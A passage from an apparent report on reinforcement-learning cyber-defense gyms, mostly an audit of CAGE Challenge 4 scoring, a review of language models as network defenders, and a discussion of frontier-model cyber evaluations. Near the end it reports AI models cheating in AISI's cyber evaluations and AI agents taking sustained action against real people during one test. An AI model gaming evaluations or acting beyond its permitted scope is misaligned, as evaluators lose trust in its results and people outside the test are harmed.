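The drop also affects experiments in which a person or program overrides a defender. Rice and colleagues discovered this in their own work, after building their recording tools to study human supervision. In place of a person, they used a rule similar to the supervisor in the Wrecker tests. For the first month, the rule sent orders without checking whether the defender was busy.

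Against Wrecker, the simulator carried out 60.5 percent of these orders for KEEP and 35.8 percent for H-MARL Expert, whose defenders were busy more of the time. When the rule held each order until the defender was idle, the simulator carried out about 99 percent.

| Result against Wrecker | Orders sent immediately | Orders held until idle |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Wrecker's added damage recovered, KEEP | 48.7% | 67.3% |
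| Share of Wrecker's added damage recovered, H-MARL Expert | 14.0% | 58.7% |
| KEEP's score, Restores spaced at least 32 steps apart | −680.42 | −490.40 |
| KEEP's score, Restores ordered as fast as possible | −874.27 | −327.54 |

From the left column, the team had concluded that H-MARL Expert was much harder to supervise than KEEP, and that spacing out orders worked better than sending them quickly. With held orders, the difference between the defenders shrank to about nine points, which may be due to chance, and sending orders quickly scored better than spacing them out. Sending them quickly had looked worse because each of the 77 orders in an average episode took a point off the score, but only 14.6 of them ran.

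Games against the stock attacker show this even more clearly. In these games, a version of the rule with no limit on its orders supervised KEEP. The score was −520.29 when the rule sent orders immediately and −192.84 when it held them. The defenders carried out the same actions in both sets of games, so the entire 327-point difference came from penalties for discarded Restores.

### How much of a score is the Restore charge?

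Even a defender that always waits loses a point for every Restore it runs. This unlisted penalty makes up a large part of both baselines' losses. The figures below come from the runs with the busy checks on.

| Average per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −187.32 | −136.43 | 50.89 |
| Restores ordered, at 1 point each | 77.46 | 37.20 | 40.26 |
| Restore charges as a share of the loss | 41.4% | 27.3% | |
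| Score without the charges | −109.86 | −99.23 | 10.63 |

About four fifths of H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP therefore comes from losing fewer points for using Restore. The two defenders lost similar numbers of points to attacks and disrupted work.

The last row doesn't predict how the defenders would rank if the organizers removed the penalty for Restore. Both teams trained their defenders in a simulator that imposed it, and different penalties would have led to different policies. A Restore also affects the rest of the score, because it can remove an attacker and keeps users from working while it runs.

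Some penalty for restoring a host is reasonable, and a comment in the code describes this one as a flat penalty for downtime. But the team also loses points separately when a Restore interrupts a user. The size of the flat penalty reflects the organizers' judgment of how much a Restore should matter. An organization that can easily reset laptops overnight might care much less about KEEP's extra 40 Restores than the score implies.

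The charge is also a smaller share of the loss when the attacker does more damage. Against Wrecker, it was 6.6 percent of KEEP's loss and 4.9 percent of H-MARL Expert's.

The charge received little attention partly because the standard evaluation records no step-by-step rewards. CAGE Challenge's *SimulationController*, the official code reference, lists a function that should break the reward down by host, but Rice and colleagues found that the function produces an error.

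### How much of a score is luck?

KEEP draws its actions at random, so it can play the same network differently every time. Starting a program from a fixed number, called a seed, makes its random draws repeatable. The official evaluation script sets a seed for the network but not for the defender's choices. Rice and colleagues ran the same two-episode test of KEEP twice and got scores of −196.5 and then −181.

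To find out how much the draws matter, they compared KEEP's four runs on the same 100 networks. On a typical network, its score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 59.39 points. Differences between the networks themselves had a standard deviation of only 21.03 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the share that came from KEEP's own draws is

59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 88.9%

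This share includes the indirect effects of each draw, because a different action by KEEP also changes what the attacker and users do next. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 71.6 to 99.8 percent, and it depends heavily on a few very erratic episodes. Without the five most erratic, the share is 72 percent.

The same figures show how precisely a 100-episode test measures KEEP. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, is

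√(59.39² + 21.03²) / √100 ≈ 6.3 points

The first two entries on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the standard error of that difference is about 8.9 points, almost twice the gap. At that level of variation, TTCP would have needed roughly 1,400 episodes per entry, instead of 100, for a gap that small to pass the usual 95 percent test. Both entries use hand-written rules and their scores may vary less than KEEP's, but the leaderboard doesn't show the spread. According to TTCP, the script calculates a standard deviation when entrants run it themselves, but only the average goes to the leaderboard. The Challenge 2 results did include confidence intervals.

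The 50.89-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is well outside this noise, but without the Restore penalties it shrinks to 10.63 points, which is much closer to the noise.

One defender can win on many more networks than another without being better. In one comparison between two runs of the same KEEP policy, one run did better on 66 of the 100 networks, a difference that would have been significant under an ordinary statistical test.

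A published score also depends on how the defender chooses actions from its policy's probabilities. When KEEP always took its most probable action instead of drawing one at random, its average score fell from −187.32 to −552.22, possibly because a policy without randomness can repeat an unhelpful action for as long as its observation stays the same. Many published comparisons omit how the defender chose its actions.

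Entrants could also alter their leaderboard scores, because the official script adds up the rewards reported by each entrant's own code instead of reading them from the simulator. Rice and colleagues cite an open report of this problem but do not claim that anyone exploited it. TTCP reserved the right to remove entries that gained an unfair advantage by exploiting the system.

### Would the same method produce the same defender again?

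More test episodes give a better estimate of one trained defender's average score, but they don't show how well its training method works in general. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch three times with different seeds. Each run lasted 2,000 updates, which is about when improvement stops, according to a comment in the training code. The three defenders averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. Only the last matched the released KEEP, and the best and worst differed by 126.7 points.

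A leaderboard can't show whether an entry came from a typical training run or a lucky one. KEEP's repository doesn't record how long the released version trained or how the team selected it, so the audit can't show which kind of run produced it either.

The retraining runs also required repairs to the released training program. It creates 25 practice networks from a single seed and returns to the same starting point at every update, then learns from only 5 of the 25 episodes it plays. As a result, it trains on one network layout, although Challenge 4 changes the layout in every episode. But there is no evidence that this exact program produced the released KEEP, and KEEP's good score on varied networks is not in doubt.

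The effects of these faults are uncertain. With one seed, training on a single layout scored −387.12, while training on varied layouts scored −316.72. Using all 25 episodes instead of 5 improved the result with that seed to −254.45, even though the defender learned from the same total number of episodes, but made no clear difference with another seed.

The busy check also affected learning. KEEP's training program skips the steps in which a defender is busy and adds any rewards from those steps to its next decision. In each of four pairs of runs, Rice and colleagues trained one copy this way and let the other keep choosing actions while busy. The copies without the check were ahead in all four pairs after 100 updates, but the copies with it were ahead after 200, 300 and 400 updates, by an average of about 250 points at the end, even when both had the check during testing. Four pairs are too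 few to measure the effect precisely, but two teams could report the same algorithm and get very different defenders because they handled busy steps differently.

### When does a Restore count as correct?

Some papers report, alongside the score, recovery precision, which is the share of a defender's recovery actions used on hosts that needed them. This is useful because a defender can score well while resetting many healthy machines, but the result depends heavily on the definition of "needed".

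Rice and colleagues scored the same KEEP Restores under two definitions of a correct Restore. KEEP's precision was 45.6 percent when a Restore counted as correct if the attacker was on the host just before the reset finished. It was 71.6 percent when a Restore counted as correct if the host had appeared in an alert since the defender last cleaned or restored it.

Suppose an employee's ordinary work sets off a false alert on a laptop in step 40, and the defender restores the laptop in step 200, though the attacker was never there. The Restore is wrong under the definition based on the attacker's presence but correct under the one based on alerts. Since an alert stays on the list until the defender acts, a slow defender accumulates more hosts that it can "correctly" restore.

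The list of alerts is also a poor guide to where the attacker is. In games against the stock attacker with a supervised KEEP, the list covered an average of 38 percent of the defended hosts at each step. Only 28.5 percent of the listed hosts held an attacker, and the list missed almost half of the hosts that did.

KEEP still did much better than chance by the stricter definition. The attacker was present on 18.9 percent of defended hosts at an average step, so restoring hosts at random would have been correct about that often. KEEP's Remove actions were less selective, with 24.1 percent correct.

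H-MARL Expert's published precision of 73 percent is calculated using the attacker's true position and counts Restores and Removes together. Rice and colleagues got 75.4 percent when they ran the H-MARL Expert team's own script. KEEP's precision for the two actions together was 33.3 percent under a slightly more lenient rule, so H-MARL Expert's higher precision is not due to a more lenient definition.

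ACDZero, the planning-based defender, is harder to assess because its paper reports a precision of 71 percent, compared with 61 percent for KEEP, without defining a correct recovery. The audit's figures also give about 61 percent for KEEP if its Restores and Removes are pooled under the alert-based definition. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that the paper's precision could measure something very different from H-MARL Expert's.

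Precision also doesn't measure how many recoveries a defender attempts. The unlimited supervisory rule was more precise than KEEP, but it ran more Restores, and the penalties for the extra Restores offset their benefit.

Results can also depend on when within a step a host is checked. Rice and colleagues first checked each host after the Restore had finished. A successful Restore had already removed the attacker by then, so it was counted as a mistake, and KEEP's precision came out below 1 percent. They corrected the error and reported it in the audit.

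### Can readers compare the published scores?

Rice and colleagues checked whether the official leaderboard and four papers from 2026 reported the exact version of each defender, the random seeds and spread of results, the scoring rule and scenario, and the attacker. None of the five reported all of these.

| Published results | Missing information or mismatch |
|---|---|
| Challenge 4 leaderboard | One average per entry, with no spread or seeds |
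| Trident | No precise identification of the retrained KEEP |
| ACDZero | No definition of recovery precision and no count of Restores |
| HC-MARL | Seven defenders instead of the standard five |
| Shaikh and colleagues' red-team evaluation | No spread, and no identification of the H-MARL version |

Some of these omissions make numbers look more comparable than they are. Trident's paper reports KEEP's score with a spread of ±1.42, the standard deviation of three averages over 500 episodes each. ACDZero's paper also uses ± for KEEP's spread, but its ±21.07 measures variation across individual episodes. That figure is surprisingly small, since the audit measured a spread of 49 to 83 points for the released KEEP. ACDZero's paper also reports the same average and spread for its own defender without tree search, and doesn't explain why.

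HC-MARL reports scores of −131.6 and −146.2 for its two versions and compares them with −181.62 for H-MARL. That is the score of H-MARL Meta, which uses a learned selector. H-MARL Expert's published score of −129.53 is slightly better than both HC-MARL scores, although its lead over −131.6 is too small to mean much. HC-MARL also used seven defenders, so its task wasn't quite the same.

HC-MARL also reports 232.5 Restores per episode in one set of trials, which conflicts with the official scoring. Each Restore deducts one point, so the Restores alone would put the score at −232.5, worse than the reported −146.2. Either the reported scores leave out this deduction, or the defender used far fewer Restores in the episodes that produced them. The audit was done without asking the HC-MARL or ACDZero teams about these discrepancies, so there may be innocent explanations.

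Shaikh and colleagues avoid some of the difficulties in their evaluation. They define their success measures, leave the reward out of them, and recalculate the results from their own recordings. They also describe every attacker they used. Readers still need to know which version of H-MARL was tested and how much the results varied.

### What should a published score include?

Rice and colleagues ask researchers to disclose five things with every Challenge 4 result:

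- **The defender:** a digital fingerprint of the trained weights, the version of the code, and whether the defender is the released copy or a retrained one.
- **Sampling and spread:** how the defender picks its actions, the seeds for both the network and the defender, the number of episodes, and what any ± figure measures.
- **The scoring rule and scenario:** what earns or loses points, and how the paper defines a correct recovery if it reports precision.
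- **The attacker:** which one the defender faced, with the conclusions limited to that attacker.
- **Action counts:** whether they include discarded orders, and how many Restores the defender ordered and completed.

A team could report most of this in a paragraph, without waiting for a new version of the simulator. The Restore counts would let readers separate the penalty for Restore actions from the rest of a score, as in the comparison of KEEP and H-MARL Expert above.

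The audit also proposes that the simulator return an error when a busy agent submits an action, include the busy signal in the standard observation, and penalize only the Restores it accepts. The evaluation script should set a seed for the defender and record each step's action, reward and true network state.

In a 2024 discussion of another problem with Restore penalties, the maintainers said they would probably leave the code unchanged because changing it would make it impossible to compare defenders after the challenge. They planned to update the documentation instead, but the reward tables that Rice and colleagues examined still omit the penalty. If the maintainers do correct the reward code, researchers will have to rerun KEEP and H-MARL Expert under the new rules before comparing them with newer defenders.

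## How do language models perform as defenders in these gyms?

Language models can defend a simulated network without any training on it, but there is little good evidence that they do it well. In Challenge 4, a team run by a small OpenAI model lost about five times as many points as a trained team. In two studies from 2026, language models beat trained defenders on other simulated networks, but neither study used a baseline of proven strength. No published research appears to test a 2026 frontier model as a defender in these gyms.

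### Connecting a text model to a gym

A language model needs an adapter, a program that turns the gym's numbers into text and the model's replies into actions. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, built one for Challenge 4. At every step, the adapter sends the model a fixed set of instructions and a description of the current situation. The instructions give the model the role of a cybersecurity expert, define the actions it may take and show sample replies. The description has six fields, shown here with invented values:

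| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Headquarters defender |
| Mission phase | 2A |
| Last action | Place a decoy on office server 2 |
| Status of last action | In progress |
| Messages from other defenders | 01000101, and three others |
| Suspicious activity | Connection to office laptop 4 from Restricted Zone B |

The model replies with one action, its target and a reason. If the adapter can't interpret the reply, it records an invalid action and the defender does nothing in that step.

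A model can misunderstand an action that its instructions don't define. When Castro and colleagues left Remove undefined, the model assumed that this action disconnected a host, but it stops malicious processes. The eight-bit messages between defenders are also easy to misread. The first five bits show whose zones suspicious activity came from, the next two give the level of compromise in the sender's own zones, and the last shows whether the sender is busy. For example, 01000101 means that suspicious activity came from the second defender's zones, the sender's own zones have a user-level compromise, and the sender is busy.

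Each request contains only the current description. This keeps requests short but leaves the model with almost no memory, even of an alert from the previous step.

Speed is the other limitation. A full team of five makes 2,500 requests in a 500-step episode. Two-episode tests with GPT-4o-mini, the fastest model that Castro and colleagues tried, took an average of 4,704.6 seconds, or just under a second per decision. Tests with trained defenders averaged 45.2 seconds. The language model's delay would probably be acceptable on a real network, since the defenders on the Swedish cyber range acted only every 30 seconds. But the standard 100-episode evaluation would need 250,000 requests and take about 65 hours.

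### Language models in Challenge 4

Castro and colleagues first tested GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 in mixed teams. In each team, the language model guarded the three headquarters zones, and four trained defenders based on KEEP guarded the deployed networks. Against the stock attacker, o3-mini scored best and DeepSeek-V3 worst, but each test had only two episodes, so the ranking is uncertain.

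They then put GPT-4o-mini in charge of all five defenders and compared this team with one of only trained defenders. Each team played two episodes against each of five scripted attackers: the stock attacker and four variants that favored aggressive scans, stealthy scans, the Impact action, or degrading services.

| Team | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained defenders (KEEP design) | −493.0 | 95.9 |
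| Five GPT-4o-mini defenders | −2547.2 | 498.8 |

The small number of episodes can't explain a gap this large. KEEP is a strong baseline, but Castro and colleagues trained their own version with the new message format, and it was probably weaker than the original. They report that its scores varied little between attackers, while the released KEEP loses only about 190 points against the stock attacker. The released version might have won by more.

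The language-model team scored worse than no defense when the attacker favored Impact. Castro and colleagues argue that the reward measures lost availability and so misses some of the security benefit. That may be true, but the trained team did much better under the same reward.

The instructions may also have lowered GPT-4o-mini's score. In preliminary tests with one language-model defender, the model scored −2888 with plain instructions, −3219 with added examples, and −3810 with examples and an expert role. Castro and colleagues used the third version for every model because it helped some other models. To keep the task realistic, they left out the reward and any mention of a game. The trained defenders had learned from that reward, so the comparison favored them.

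### What the models' explanations revealed

A language model can output a reason for each action, unlike a trained policy such as KEEP. Castro and colleagues collected 499 decisions that o3-mini made during one episode in a mixed team. They used software to sort the decisions into four groups by the similarity of their reasons, then summarized each group by hand.

| Decisions | Main pattern |
|---|---|
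| 202 | Placing decoys or running Analyze when nothing looked suspicious |
| 103 | Following up repeated low-level alerts or warnings from other defenders |
| 93 | Investigating why a decoy or an Analyze action had failed |
| 101 | Ordering a new action while an earlier one was still running |

In the last group, the simulator discarded orders that o3-mini gave while the defender was busy. The description o3-mini received showed when an action was in progress, but the instructions didn't list Sleep as an option, so the model had no proper way to wait. The discarded orders were mainly Analyze actions, which carry no penalty, so they wasted requests without lowering the score.

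The explanations also showed that the model sometimes attributed a message to the wrong defender or misstated what an action meant. It avoided Restore almost entirely, possibly because the instructions warned that restoring a host would interrupt users. A person could find and correct these problems more easily than bad behavior encoded in a neural network's weights. But an action with a plausible explanation can still be ineffective, and the model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

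### A security model in a modified Challenge 2

Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a much smaller model in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They used Cyber Risk Llama, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and had already been trained on security text. It defended against an attacker resembling B-line in the group's modified version of Challenge 2, introduced in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*. This version lets the defender patch, isolate and reconnect hosts. It also changes the rewards and observations, so its scores, which can be positive, are not comparable with the contest's.

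The team repeatedly revised the instructions until the model scored better. The final version has the model consider a fixed series of factors, including how important each host is and whether its activity looks suspicious. With it, the model averaged about 70 points across ten runs of 50 episodes, roughly 35 percent more than with the team's earlier instructions. The model needed no training in the gym, but people tuned its instructions using the same scores.

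The team then transferred the model's behavior to a small neural network with 64,910 parameters, about one for every 123,000 in the original. This process is called distillation:

1. The language model reads the situation and recommends an action.
2. The small network has to take that action, so it performs as well as its teacher from the start.
3. Training adjusts the small network to make the recommended action more probable next time.
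4. After 240 episodes, the small network plays alone.

The third step tries to reduce the loss

*L* = −ln π(*a* | *s*)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the small network gives to the teacher's action *a* in situation *s*. If that probability is 10 percent, the loss is 2.30. If it is 90 percent, the loss is only 0.11, so the network has little left to correct.

The small distilled network performed about as well as the language model and outscored a defender trained with plain PPO. Tholl and colleagues trained the PPO defender for 50,000 episodes in each of ten runs. Some runs overtook the distilled network, and the PPO average occasionally did so after 23,000 episodes, but the average never stayed ahead.

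The contest results showed that plain PPO is a weak baseline for this network. King and colleagues used a harder test, comparing their graph-based defender with the contest's top two entries. To make the same comparison, Tholl and colleagues would have had to retrain those entries for their modified gym, but without it their result doesn't show that a language model can beat the best trained defenders.

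Another of their experiments suggests that PPO was learning poorly. They gradually withdrew the teacher and let the small network learn from the gym's rewards, as in their earlier study, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*. The network's score fell to that of plain PPO. They tried seven remedies, such as changing the learning rates or withdrawing the teacher more slowly, but none consistently beat the teacher.

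The decline in score looks more like a failure of training than a conflict between good security and the reward. Tholl and colleagues suggest that the rewards may favor a different policy from the teacher's. But the score they measured is the sum of those same rewards, so it should have risen if PPO had found a policy that earned more reward.

They repeated the comparison on nine other computer networks with 4 to 12 hosts, distilling a new small neural network for each. With seven hosts, the PPO defender overtook the distilled one after about 700 episodes. With five, six, eight or nine hosts, it had roughly caught up by episode 1,250. The distilled defenders had more consistent scores, but their main advantage on these computer networks was learning faster.

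### Language models at two levels of command

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) divides the defender's job between a planner and an executor. Every five steps, the planner chooses a subnet to protect. At every step, the executor places a decoy there, isolates a host or does nothing. A language model in both roles therefore makes 120 decisions in a 100-step episode.

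One study tested six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in CyberWheel, on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. None of the models was trained on the task. The scripted attacker followed a fixed sequence from scanning to disrupting a server. The baseline used PPO for both roles and was trained separately for each network. Each combination played 20 episodes, all from the same random seed.

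The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, the best model overall. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of steps in which the attacker moved to another host. The second is the percentage in which it completed its final, disruptive action.

| Network | PPO in both roles | Llama planner, PPO executor | Llama in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hosts | 5.32 / 1.22 | 7.15 / 16.45 | 1.15 / 0.10 |
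| 100 hosts | 14.88 / 5.10 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 1.40 / 0.05 |
| 1,010 hosts | 17.95 / 15.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

Llama almost eliminated disruption when it was both planner and executor. When it was only the planner, it helped on the two larger networks but made disruption far more frequent on the smallest. On the largest network, three planners produced identical results to two decimal places, so the choice of planner apparently made no difference there. The executor's decisions seem to matter more, although the study did not test a PPO planner with a language-model executor.

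Larger models and models trained for security did not reliably defend better. Qwen3-32B did almost as well as Llama-3.3-70B, while the smallest model did about as badly as PPO on the largest network. A 70-billion-parameter security model limited the attacker's movement to 1.30 percent of steps on the smallest network but only to 14.45 percent on the largest. An 8-billion-parameter security model did better on the largest network than on the middle one. The experiments used a single seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

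The larger uncertainty is how much the successful models disrupted the network. The simulator deducts 10 points when a defender isolates a clean host, and the defender cannot reconnect a host afterwards. Doppalapudi and colleagues do not report the scores or the number of isolated hosts, so a defender that isolated most of the network could do very well on both measures in the table while preventing staff from working. Unnecessary shutdowns were the main reason trained defenders did badly on the Swedish cyber range, so the missing figures could change the conclusion.

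The strength of the baseline is also unclear. Doppalapudi and colleagues trained it themselves and did not include a defender built by others or a hand-written rule for comparison. The defender's observations include an estimate of how far the attack on each host has progressed, so a rule that isolates the host with the most advanced attack would have been a useful comparison.

### Language models as coaches and reward writers

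A language model can also help train a defender without taking part in the defense itself, which avoids the delay and cost of consulting it at every step. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, to help train PPO defenders in Challenges 1 and 2.

Their program records situations in which an attack has just spread to another host. It periodically sends up to 20 of them to Gemini, which recommends a response for each affected host, such as Remove or Restore. During training, the defender receives a bonus of up to 0.01 points if its action in such a situation matches the advice. Gemini never chooses the defender's actions. With the published settings and one copy of the simulator, a training run of 300,000 steps needs about 13 requests.

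The table gives average scores after 300,000 steps, from 20 test episodes of 100 steps each. The last column shows the best of three versions of a standard method that rewards progress toward safer situations without a language model.

| Challenge and attacker | Coached by Gemini | Plain PPO | Standard bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge 1, B-line | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| Challenge 1, Meander | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
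| Challenge 2, B-line | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| Challenge 2, Meander | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

Coaching helped most early in training. Against B-line in Challenge 2, the coached defender averaged −61.3 after 100,000 steps, compared with −89.7 for plain PPO. By the end of training, the gap was under four points. Both defenders still scored worse than CardiffUni's 2022 entry against either attacker, even though CardiffUni's design had to handle both attackers and the coach's instructions differed for each.

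The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of Gemini's advice. If an attack spreads to a host missing from Gemini's latest reply, the program automatically gives the full bonus for restoring that host. Martinez and colleagues did not test this fallback alone, so a fixed rule that favors Restore might account for some of the improvement.

In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write the rewards for a PPO defender. The defender protected a 15-host CyberWheel network and could add a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The gym's expert-written reward deducted 20 points for placing a decoy. When asked for a more proactive defender, Claude changed this to a 20-point bonus. After a further request, it wrote a second version that deducted 5 points for either placing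 a decoy or doing nothing.

Claude also wrote "stealthy" and "aggressive" versions of the attacker's rewards, which form part of the defender's reward. The team trained a defender for each of the nine combinations and tested each in 50 episodes. The table shows by how many steps each defender delayed the attacker's first disruptive action in at least 95 percent of episodes.

| Attacker rewards used in training | Expert's defender reward | Claude's first version | Claude's second version |
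|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| "Stealthy" | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| "Aggressive" | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The expert's defender reward did best with the original attacker rewards, and Claude's second version did best with the "stealthy" and "aggressive" ones. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a defender should switch strategies according to the type of attacker. However, the attacker followed the same script throughout, and the three sets of attacker rewards changed only how many points its actions were worth during training. The results therefore compare nine reward schemes, not responses to three kinds of attacker. The figures also depend on the two or three fastest attacks in each set of 50, so differences of a few steps are weak evidence that Claude's rewards were better.

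### Tests of 2026 frontier models

The models that acted as defenders in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and most were small by the standards of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is newer, but it served only as a coach.

Two recent papers test stronger models, but neither has them defend a simulated network in one of these gyms. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) evaluates GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, among others, on offensive and defensive security tasks. *SecRespond* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 on incident response after a break-in. *DefenderBench* (2025) includes CyberBattleSim, converted into a text game, but the language model plays the attacker, as it does in the evaluation by Shaikh and colleagues.

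A test of a frontier model in a gym would have to distinguish poor defense from refusal. On the attack tasks in *Beyond Success Rate*, Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, and one version of GPT-5.6 refused about 91 percent. Models may refuse defensive work less often, but if a gym counted each refusal as doing nothing, a capable model that often refused would score very poorly.

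## What can these gyms add to an assessment of a frontier AI model?

A gym can measure how well a model chooses responses while an attack is under way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models on simulated networks where nobody responds to the attacker, so those tests don't measure this skill. But a gym can't test whether a model can find a new vulnerability, read real logs or repair a real server, and its scores can't establish whether a model helps attackers more than defenders.

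### What do current assessments measure?

AISI is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported two kinds of test on a new Anthropic model. One kind was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model had completed any tasks at that level.

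The other test used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The model gets the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and can use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

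AISI states that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alerts. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI already knew about this gap in 2025, when *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of capture-the-flag tests. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by May 2026, a newer version of Mythos had completed both of AISI's ranges and AISI was building harder tests with active defenses. In July, AISI wrote that its ranges still had no active defenders.

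AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes the next range, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. AISI had disabled both models' cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

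Zero Energy ran software that automatically protects individual machines. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had no security operations center, the team that watches alerts, and no human or AI incident response, so nobody could investigate an alert, isolate a machine or change a stolen password. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

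Other published results for GPT-6 Astra also concern attack. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* highlights OpenAI's report that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in browser and operating system targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94 percent for Sol to 100 percent for Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Average success in evading detection barely changed, from 51 to 52 percent. An attacker has little reason to hide on a range without defenders, so such a range could show the first two improvements but miss the lack of progress in evasion.

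Some work has looked at using frontier models for defense. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had used several of them to look for weaknesses in its own research platform, and that every model found something worth fixing. Intertek's *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026) describes a pilot that the British government ran with AISI to test whether frontier AI could help protect public-sector systems. Finding weaknesses before an attack is valuable, but it takes a different skill from deciding what to do during one.

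### The case for a gym

A gym can have the same model attack or defend a network. Shaikh and colleagues have used language models as attackers in CAGE Challenge 4, and Castro and colleagues have used them as defenders. An evaluator could combine these approaches by testing an older and a newer model in both roles. The scores below are invented.

| | Older model defends | Newer model defends |
|---|---|---|
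| Older model attacks | −300 | −200 |
| Newer model attacks | −700 | −350 |

The defender loses 400 more points if only the attacker upgrades, but 50 more if both do. Testing the attacker alone would show the larger loss but not how much of it a better defender can avoid.

A gym also records the true state of every host at every step, so the evaluator can measure how long each intrusion lasted and count how many healthy machines the defender restored. This is harder on virtual machines, as the broken attack tool on the Swedish cyber range showed.

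Gyms also make it easier to repeat a test many times, because they can run hundreds of episodes in parallel, although the model's decisions still cost money. Three successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Measuring a 30 percent success rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 attempts. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 80 attempts would take more than 1,200 hours and cost about $13,400.

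An evaluator can hold the attacker fixed while changing the defender, or change one attacker behavior at a time, as Rice and colleagues did with the milder versions of Wrecker. The evaluator can also adjust the rate of false alerts. Varying that rate would be a useful test of a language model, since false alerts hurt the trained defenders' performance so much in Sweden.

Gyms are also safer because a model in one can only pick from a list of simulated moves. If it has no other tools, it can't act on a real system. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and added tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations around the start of October.

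### The case against

Zero Energy shows how much a gym omits. To get into the hardened services, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Their work drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography. Challenge 4 reduces all of this to a single action that takes four steps, and a model could choose that action equally well without ever having written a working exploit.

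The gyms also leave out much of real defense. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised organizations to take unneeded systems off the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours, watch continuously for intruders, and prepare to isolate and recover machines. A Challenge 4 defender practices isolation, recovery, and a very simplified kind of monitoring. It never has to write a patch or find out which machines the organization owns.

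The gyms can still test response decisions, meaning which host to act on, what to do there, and when. These decisions matter, but they don't require a frontier model, since hand-written rules lead the Challenge 4 leaderboard. Given Singh and colleagues' estimate of unavoidable losses, a perfect defender could beat those rules by only about 54 points against the stock attacker. That attacker is therefore a poor choice for comparing very capable models. Wrecker leaves much more room for improvement.

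Another problem is that a language model could score well on a public scenario by remembering it from training. CybORG's code is public, as are the weights of KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and many papers discuss good tactics for the CAGE networks. Masukawa and colleagues have released more than 13,000 records of play, 10,000 of them from Challenge 4, which they converted into natural-language logs. A model trained on this material might know where the attacker starts, how the stock attacker behaves, and that every Restore carries an unlisted penalty.

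A model can get a misleading score by cheating as well as by relying on memory. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A gym's short list of moves gives a model fewer opportunities to cheat, provided that the model can't reach the simulator's files.

### Ranges with live defenders

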